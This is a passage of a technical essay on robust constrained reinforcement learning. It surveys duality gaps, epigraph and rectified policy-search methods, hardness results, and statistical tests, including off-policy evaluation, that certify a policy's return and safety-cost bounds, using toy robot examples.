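The robot can close the gap by randomizing once per run instead of at every step. With probability 0.45 it tries to rest at every opportunity, and otherwise it never rests. The guaranteed safety reward is $0.45\times2/9=0.1$, and the guaranteed return is $0.55\times2+0.45\times16/11=193/110\approx1.755$, which equals the dual value. Averaging the action probabilities instead, so that the robot tries to rest with probability 0.45 at every step, guarantees a return of only 1.711.

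Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove strong duality, meaning no duality gap, for an agent that draws one deterministic policy at random at the start of each run, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* explains. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of policies.

The coin flip has two drawbacks. In 55 per cent of runs the robot never rests and incurs the maximum cost, which is acceptable only if the budget is meant as an average. The agent also has to store every policy it may draw. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that this collection grows with each round of training in Zhang and colleagues' method.

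### Conflicting gradients and the epigraph method

Even without a gap, an algorithm must still find the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at the chosen λ. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* shows that gradient steps can fail to find it with just two models. At one policy in its example, a small shift toward the other action improves the objective in the first model but worsens the constraint in the second by slightly more. No small change helps, although switching actions in every state would be a clear improvement. For any discount factor, the paper constructs a problem in which the policy where gradient steps get stuck falls short by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the shortfall is about 18.6 on a scale where returns range from 0 to 100.

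The paper's alternative is the epigraph form, which treats return as one more constraint. The designer picks a target return $L$ and looks for the policy whose largest violation is smallest:

$$\Delta_L=\min_\pi\max\Big\{L-\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,P),\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,P)-b\Big\}.$$

If $\Delta_L\le0$, some policy guarantees a return of $L$ within budget. The algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, finds the highest such $L$ by bisection. For the two-state robot, it would accept targets of 1 and 1.5, reject 1.75, accept 1.625 and converge to 1.727. It needs no Lagrange multiplier, so the duality gap does not arise. For each target, it improves the policy by following the gradient of whichever quantity is most over its limit, so it never adds two conflicting gradients.

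The reformulation is correct, but an erratum on the paper's first page withdraws the claim that these gradient steps always reach the best policy. The proof assumed that the minimum over a set of gradients equals the minimum over their weighted averages. The two can differ. For example, slopes of −1 and +1 are both nonzero but average to zero. When two violations tie, the algorithm can follow one gradient and then the other, so the steps cancel. Ties are hard to avoid because the return and budget constraints usually both bind at the highest achievable target.

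Because the proof fails, the main guarantee, that EpiRC-PGS finds a near-optimal policy after about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ evaluations for an error of $\varepsilon$, is no longer established. The experiments are unaffected, so the algorithm remains a reasonable heuristic. On randomly generated problems with five constraints, it quickly found feasible policies with a good objective value in all three settings, while the Lagrangian versions failed to find a feasible policy in some.

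### How hard the search is

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that the flaw cannot be repaired in general. Their smallest counterexample has three states, two actions, two possible models and one cost to minimize, with no constraint. Always choosing the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always choosing the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Yet the second policy is a strict local minimum. In the first model, a small shift toward the first action in state 1 only delays a cost by one step, while the same shift in state 2 leads to a cost that the agent would otherwise avoid. The second model swaps the two states. Any small change to the second policy therefore raises the worst-case cost, and gradient descent that starts there stays nearby.

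Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even with two models. The proof encodes the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each stage, the policy assigns one number to a group. The cost under the first model is the sum of one group, and the cost under the second is the sum of the other, so the worst-case cost is half the total only if the sums are equal. For 3, 5 and 8, the policy has to put 8 in a group by itself. Evaluating any one policy is still easy, because it only requires solving one system of linear equations per model.

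Li's two models differ in many states at once, so they do not form a rectangular set. Kitamura and colleagues extend the hardness result to rectangular sets by adding constraints. They start from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of setting true-or-false variables so that at least one of the three conditions in every clause is satisfied. In their construction, nature picks a clause, and the agent picks one of its three variables and then sets it to true or false. The variable's state does not record which clause led there, so the agent has to give the variable the same value for every clause.

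Each clause has its own hazard cost, and the cost-worst model for that cost sends the agent to that clause, so a policy can meet all the budgets only if it satisfies the whole formula. At $\gamma=0.9$ each budget is about 8.18, and if the formula has no solution, every policy exceeds some budget by at least 0.37. Deciding whether any policy is feasible is therefore NP-hard.

This reduction needs one constraint per clause, so the hard problems have many constraints. With a single budget and a tractable rectangular set, feasibility is easy to decide. The designer ignores reward and minimizes the worst-case cost. This is an ordinary robust MDP, which dynamic programming can solve. If the minimum is within budget, the policy that achieves it is feasible. For the two-state robot, that policy always tries to rest. Neither hardness proof shows how hard it is to find the highest guaranteed return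 with a rectangular set and only one budget.

### When gradient steps do work

Kitamura and colleagues also prove that gradient descent reaches the optimum of a robust problem if the starting distribution gives every state some probability and either of two conditions holds. The first is that each policy has a unique worst-case transition model. The second allows ties, but one of the tied models must give costs at least as high as the others' for every action in every state. Rectangular sets meet the second condition when there is only one quantity to optimize, which is why robustness alone is manageable and the difficulty begins when a second quantity with its own worst case is added.

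In the epigraph form, the first condition would hold if, for every policy, a single model gave both the lowest return and the highest cost, and no other model gave either. Both gradients would then come from the same dynamics, and the original guarantee would apply again, as it does when the dynamics are known.

The condition is hard to meet. Li shows that a finite set of models has a unique worst case for every policy only if the same model is the worst case each time. For five networks fitted to the same data, four would never be the worst case. Penalizing the adversary for leaving the nominal model can make the worst case unique in larger sets, but the penalized value then understates the true worst-case cost. Return and cost could still have different worst-case models. Even where the theorem applies, its bound on the number of steps contains a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$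 at $\gamma=0.99$.

### Two algorithms that avoid the multiplier

Rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO) works directly on the two worst-case values. If a constraint falls short by more than a tolerance, the next policy step improves that constraint. If the constraints are satisfied but return is below the current target, the step improves return. If return also meets the target, RRPO saves the policy and resets the target to its return. The printed algorithm takes no policy step in this last case, so an implementation has to add one that improves return, or it will stop at the first policy that passes.

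The first version of *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* claimed convergence to the optimum. Reviewers' comments exposed a mistake in one inequality, and the corrected theorem leaves an error proportional to $c$, the largest total variation distance between two models at any state and action. This error affects the constraints as well as the return. One term in the proof is $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the difference in visiting frequencies between two worst-case models. At $\gamma=0.99$, where returns can reach 100, that term is below 1 only if the frequencies differ by less than 0.00005. The corrected theorem is consistent with the hardness result because $c$ is 1, its maximum, in the hard problems.

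In the paper's grid world, a short path to the target runs beside penalty cells and a longer one avoids them. The agent trained where every move succeeded but sometimes slipped in the tests. RRPO learned the longer path, while CRPO, a similar method without robustness, took the short one. This result supports planning for the worst case, but it is weak evidence about duality because CRPO ignores model uncertainty. A more relevant test used the simulated runner HalfCheetah, where RRPO outperformed a robust Lagrangian method while staying within an energy limit.

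Ganguly and colleagues propose RNPG, which combines the objective and the constraints in one expression. They write the objective as a loss $J_0$ to be minimized and solve

$$\min_\pi\max\Big\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{M},\;\max_n\big(J_n(\pi)-b_n+\xi\big)\Big\},$$

where each $J$ is a worst-case value and $\xi$ is a safety margin. The large constant $M$ (written λ in the paper, though it is not a Lagrange multiplier) makes the constraints dominate until the policy meets them. After that, the steps reduce the loss. RNPG needs no bisection, and the paper reports much shorter running times in seconds:

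| Task | RNPG | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.9 | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | 49 | 191 | 290 |
| Random MDP (Garnet) | 78 | 290 | 453 |
| Modified Frozen-Lake | 160 | 454 | 620 |
| Garbage collector | 177 | 345 | 490 |

In the river-swim task, where rewards lie at both banks and the water gets more dangerous toward one of them, RNPG found a feasible policy and EpiRC-PGS did not. These results do not depend on any hardness theorem.

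The theory is more fragile because its main theorem relies on three restrictive assumptions. Under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees a feasible policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps. The same guarantee for all robust constrained MDPs would contradict the NP-hardness result unless P = NP.

The first assumption is that the optimal policy stays within every budget by a known margin $\xi$. Small changes to such a policy also stay within budget, so it is a local optimum of the problem without budgets. If the set is rectangular and the starting states cover every state, the theorem of Kitamura and colleagues implies that the policy is also a global optimum of that problem. The assumption thus limits the result to cases where removing the budgets would not improve the best guaranteed objective. It excludes the two-state robot, whose best policy has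 no margin.

The paper also requires $\gamma p\le\beta p_0$ for some $\beta<1$, where $p$ is any transition probability in the set and $p_0$ is its nominal value. At $\gamma=0.99$, no probability can exceed its nominal value by more than about 1 per cent. In the warehouse aisle, the nominal chance of meeting a person was 0.10 and the data allowed 0.14, but this assumption would cap the chance at 0.101. The assumption also rules out large versions of the 3-SAT construction, where nature can send the agent to any clause with certainty.

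The last assumption is that a single policy is optimal from every starting state. The two-state robot violates this assumption too. If it starts at rest, it has already earned a safety reward of 1 and should never rest again, but if it starts at work, it should try to rest 42 per cent of the time. A second theorem doesn't require a known margin and allows a constraint violation of up to $\varepsilon$. It needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps, and its proof uses a lemma that relies on the other two assumptions. The hardness result is consistent with both theorems, but it rules out extending them to robust constrained MDPs in general.

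### Checking a policy instead of trusting the search

A designer can get valid bounds without finding the best policy. For a fixed policy, both worst-case calculations are efficient when the set of models is rectangular and tractable, such as one based on L1 distance or KL divergence. They are also easy for a finite list of models, whether or not it is rectangular. For other sets, the calculations can be intractable even for a fixed policy, so it helps to choose a set that avoids this.

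The training method then affects only how good the policy is. A designer can train with RRPO, RNPG or even a Lagrangian, save policies along the way, run both worst-case calculations on each, and keep the one with the highest guaranteed return among those whose worst-case cost is within budget. The bounds still hold for a policy chosen as the best of many, as long as the uncertainty set contains the real dynamics. If no saved policy qualifies and there is only one budget, minimizing the worst-case cost either produces a feasible policy or proves that none exists.

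Linear programming can also limit how much return the search has missed. It solves the ordinary constrained MDP exactly for any single model in the set. No policy that is safe in all the models can guarantee a higher return over the set than this optimum, because it must also be safe in that one model. For the two-state robot, each model gives an upper limit of 1.9. The stationary policy guarantees a return of 1.727, which is therefore at least about 91 per cent of the best possible guarantee.

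## Checking both bounds against real data

Real runs can test the two bounds directly, whereas no calculation inside a model can show that the uncertainty set contains the real dynamics. The test uses only the claimed bounds and the rewards and costs that the policy produces in those runs, so it works the same way whether the bounds came from a penalty, worst-case models or a classifier that may be slightly wrong.

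### Accepting or rejecting a pair of bounds

Suppose a designer claims that the robot's action "go" has a return of at least $L=4.5$ and a cost of at most $U=0.4$. An evaluator can test the claim in four steps:

1. Freeze the policy, the model and both numbers, and fix the acceptable chance of a wrong acceptance, say 5 per cent.
2. Collect independent runs that nobody has used to fit the model, tune a penalty or choose the policy.
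3. Compute a lower confidence limit for return and an upper confidence limit for cost, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of error.
4. Accept the pair if the limit for return is at least $L$, the limit for cost is at most $U$, and $U$ is within the budget.

A claim that fails this test may still be true, because a small sample gives wide confidence limits. The evaluator can call the cost bound false only if the lower confidence limit for cost is above $U$. If the bound fails the test but the lower limit is not above $U$, the data are inconclusive.

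The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a fifth of the logged runs to find one candidate policy and tests that candidate once on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found". *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) tests a lower bound on one quantity and an upper bound on another, allotting half the error probability to each. It also keeps failed runs in the sample and gives them the worst possible score.

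Dropping failed runs would be a mistake, because a run that fails early has little time to incur cost. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated car with and without sensor noise. The noise reduced the share of runs over the cost budget from 20 to 15 per cent, but raised the share that failed the task from zero to 70 per cent. A policy's acceptance also applies only to the conditions tested. Another of their policies failed in 3 per cent of runs without noise and 39 per cent with it.

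### Scores that hide a failed cost bound

Suppose the robot's return is 5.5 and its cost is 0.5 in a long test. The return is 1.0 above its lower bound, and the cost is 0.1 above its upper bound. Each difference is a tenth of that quantity's range, so the scaled margins, one positive and one negative, average to zero even though the cost is 25% above its bound.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) uses hospital records to learn treatments for sepsis. A policy trained only for survival raised the estimated survival score from 65 to 98 but doubled the penalty for rarely used treatments, from 14 to 28. The score minus the penalty still rose, from 51 to 70. In simulated grids, training on a weighted sum often left one objective worse than under the old policy, however much data there was. Adding a separate constraint for each objective made such failures rarer, but they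 were still common when data were scarce. Only the two methods that also allowed for uncertainty in the estimates kept failures below the chosen limit of 10 per cent, whatever the amount of data.

Model likelihood can make the problem even harder to see, because it averages over every transition. Suppose a person steps in front of the robot on one step in 1,000, and the model gives this half its real probability. The model then predicts half the real cost, but its average log-likelihood per step is only 0.0002 below that of a perfect model. Lambert and colleagues found that higher likelihood does not always mean higher reward either, so a good likelihood does not support either bound.

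### How many runs the test needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size without assuming anything about the distribution except its range. If each run's value lies in an interval of width $B$, the true mean is beyond the measured mean by more than $\varepsilon$ in a given direction with probability at most $\delta$, provided that

$$n\ge\frac{B^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The robot's cost has range $B=1$. Certifying a cost of at most 0.4 from a measured 0.3 leaves a margin of 0.1, which requires 150 runs at 95 per cent confidence. Certifying return as well means halving $\delta$ to 0.025. Return has a margin of 1.0 and a range of 10, so the ratio of margin to range is the same as for cost, and both bounds need 185 runs.

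Those figures assume a measured cost of 0.3 or lower. If a policy's real cost is exactly 0.3, its measured cost will be that low only about half the time. The policy needs about 330 runs to pass the 95 per cent cost test nine times out of ten.

Rare hazards are harder because a small budget leaves a small margin, and halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. If each run costs either 0 or 1, an exact binomial limit, known as Clopper–Pearson, needs far fewer. The table shows how many runs without a single hazard would certify each bound at 95 per cent confidence:

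| Bound on cost | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,497,867 | 2,995 |

Each hazard that occurs raises the number of runs needed. With six hazards, certifying a cost of 0.01 takes about 1,180 runs. GS and colleagues calculate that certifying a failure rate of at most 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred.

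A wide range also increases the number of runs needed when cost accumulates over a long run. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost of up to 1 per step, the discounted cost can reach 100, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 14,979 runs for a margin of 1. Stopping each run after 690 steps leaves out at most 0.1 of discounted cost, which the evaluator should add to the measured cost. In one of the tests by GS and colleagues, 10,000 runs gave a mean cost of 29 with an upper limit of 44. The mean reward was 22, but its lower limit was −278 because the assumed range of reward was 20 times wider. Bounds that use the measured variance can help, although *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) notes that at 100 runs their width still depends mostly on the range.

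Certifying how often a run exceeds some limit is easier, since each run either exceeds it or doesn't, but this is a different guarantee from a bound on the mean. The policy with a mean cost of 29 passed a test that allowed 5 per cent of runs to fail the task or cost more than 100, even though its mean was above the limit of 25 it had been trained to meet. For designers who worry about the worst runs, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* reports the average cost of the worst 10 per cent.

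### Testing a policy without running it

A robot with a cost of 0.3 will cause about 45 hazards in 150 test runs, which may be unacceptable. The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates the new policy's cost from runs of an older policy $\pi_b$. Each logged run $\tau$ gets an importance weight,

$$w(\tau)=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

so runs that the new policy would produce more often count for more. The dynamics cancel in this ratio, so the estimate does not need a model. The average of $w(\tau)C(\tau)$ equals the real cost in expectation, provided that the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take.

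Long runs are a problem because the weights multiply at every step. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. After 100 steps the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is about 50, so 5,000 logged runs are only as useful as about 100 runs of the new policy. After 200 steps, they are only as useful as about two. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this exponential growth in variance the "curse of horizon".

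Confidence limits degrade even more than estimates, because they must allow for the largest possible weight. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) evaluated a policy for driving a car up a hill, using 100,000 runs of 20 steps. The return lay between 0 and 1 and the estimate was 0.191, but a single weighted return could in theory reach about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower limit of −5,831,000. The paper's inequality, which caps large weighted returns at a threshold chosen on a separate 5% of the data, gave 0.154.

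Capping can only lower an average, so a lower bound on return stays valid after capping, but an upper bound on cost may not. A valid upper bound on cost can be found by weighting the safety reward instead, capping the weighted values, and subtracting the resulting lower bound from the maximum cost. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) obtains upper bounds by reversing the sign of the variable. This is also valid, but it puts the long tail on the side where capping is not allowed.

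Using safety reward also keeps the cost bound valid when the log is missing actions that the new policy takes. Suppose the old policy never entered an aisle, and the new one enters it half the time and meets a hazard each time. The logged runs contain no hazards, so the weighted cost is 0, although the real cost is 0.5. Every logged run has a weight of one half, so the weighted safety reward is 0.5, which gives the correct cost bound of 0.5. If the aisle were harmless, the bound would still be 0.5, which is higher than the real cost but still valid.

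This adds noise, because a nearly safe policy has a safety reward close to its maximum in almost every run, so the weights' full variance enters the estimate. With the 5,000 runs of 100 steps above and a real cost of 0.01 per run, the upper limit would be about 0.17, even under a normal approximation. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) makes such an approximation when it applies a one-sided t-test to weighted cost. I would treat the t-test as a screening test, because if the log happens to contain none of the few hazardous runs with very large weights, both the average and its apparent spread are too small.

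### Reducing the variance

One way to shorten the product is to weight each state by how much more often the new policy visits it than the old one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation in which the variance of these ratios grew only from 0.13 to 6.28 as runs lengthened from 4 to 64 steps, while the variance of whole-run weights grew geometrically. But the ratios are unknown, and an error in them biases the result. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) also shows that this weighting does not always reduce variance in finite runs.

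A doubly robust estimator starts from the learned model's prediction and corrects it with weighted real data. If the action probabilities are known and the model is fitted on separate data, the estimate is unbiased however poor the model is, and a good model reduces the variance. According to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use normal approximations.

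Off-policy evaluation remains difficult in recent work. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls off-policy evaluation of cost constraints "highly unstable" and avoids it during training. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes high-confidence evaluation as relatively underdeveloped. It builds intervals by generating new runs from a fitted model, for problems with a small number of discrete states.

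More progress has come from methods that allow a few real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs some real runs with simulated ones, measures the average difference, and uses it to correct a much larger set of simulations. (The printed two-stage algorithm defines the difference as real minus simulated but then subtracts it, when it should be added.) The gain depends on close agreement between paired runs. Each difference can range from −1 to 1, so under Hoeffding's inequality the correction alone would need 600 real runs for a margin of 0.1, four times as many as direct testing. The paper instead uses an interval that narrows when the differences vary little.

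That interval comes from a betting argument, which also lets the evaluator stop early. To test whether the robot's cost could be 0.4 or more, the evaluator tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets that the cost is lower. With suitable stakes, each run without a hazard multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.17 and each hazard multiplies it by 0.75. If the cost is at least 0.4, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The evaluator can therefore check after every run and certify the 0.4 bound as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the real cost is 0.3, this takes about 140 runs on average. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) uses a simulator to choose the stakes, so a poor simulator makes the test take longer but does not invalidate the result.

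The policy that collects the data also matters. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, derive a data-collection policy that satisfies a safety constraint during the test and gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance, with lower variance than running the new policy itself.

### When the policy changes or has competitors

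A bound over an uncertainty set holds for every policy if the set contains the real dynamics, whereas a test on real runs applies only to the policy tested. Further optimization moves the policy toward actions whose hazard cost the model underestimates, possibly in states the earlier policy never visited, so the earlier test is weak evidence about the new policy.

Reusing the same test data after each update does not solve this, because the data then influence which policies reach the test. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that repeated rounds of their algorithm had an error probability of at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects this limit to $k\delta$ after $k$ rounds, so ten rounds at 5 per cent could have an error probability of up to 50 per cent. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) handles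 a sequence of candidates by fixing each one before its test, never training it on the test data, and giving each test its own share of the total error probability. It combines capped importance weights with a betting bound, so each test can stop at any time.

Choosing among many candidates creates a similar bias, even without retraining. Suppose 20 policies all have a real cost of 0.4 and each gets 100 test runs. The lowest measured cost will average about 0.31, which is within a budget of 0.35. If the designer also favours high measured return, the chosen policy's return estimate will tend to be too high, making both bounds less reliable.

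The cleanest remedy is to choose the winner first and then test it with 185 fresh runs. Certifying all 20 policies at once, with a total error probability of 5 per cent, would take 335 runs for each, or 6,700 altogether. If there are no fresh data, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that adapts to the strength of the selection. Bastani and colleagues warn that such corrections assume unbiased estimates for the candidates. Averages of real runs are unbiased, but a learned model's predictions usually are not. Yet 53 of the 55 *Management Science* papers they surveyed relied on a model to evaluate the policies.

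### Signs of trouble

Some failures are visible before a formal test, or explain one afterwards:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost falls as pessimism about reward rises | The pessimistic model avoids rewarding hazards | Cost in the reward-worst, nominal and cost-worst models |
| λ goes to zero while measured cost is over budget | The update for λ uses a cost estimate that is too low, perhaps from a model that itself depends on λ | The same update with measured or cost-worst cost |
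| Cost errors cluster where the model predicts stalling or early termination | Imagined runs end, or stand still, before they reach the hazard | Whether real runs continue from those states, and what cost the model assigns after stopping |
| No policy is feasible | The penalty or uncertainty set is too large, the log is too small, or the budget is impossible | The lowest achievable cost in the nominal model and in the worst case |

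To find a cluster, the evaluator has to break the cost error down by situation. For each state in the test runs, the evaluator can compare the predicted cost of the next 50 steps with the measured cost, then group the results by whether the model predicted that the robot would keep moving. The overall average error may look small if the model overestimates cost in open space and underestimates it beyond the predicted stalls. Once the designer has used these runs to repair the model, the runs become training data, and the repaired model has to be tested on new ones.

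Infeasibility often comes from the cost estimator. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried choosing actions with cost estimates fitted to logged data. The estimates exceeded the limit so often that the agent kept falling back on the lowest-cost action and earned little reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) deliberately adds a multiple of the disagreement among several cost networks to its cost estimate, and acknowledges that this leaves fewer policies to choose from.

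To find the cause, the designer can minimize hazard cost alone. If the minimum is over budget even in the nominal model, more caution will not help, and either the task or the budget probably has to change. If only the worst-case minimum is over budget, the most useful data come from the states and actions that contribute most to the gap between the two minimums.
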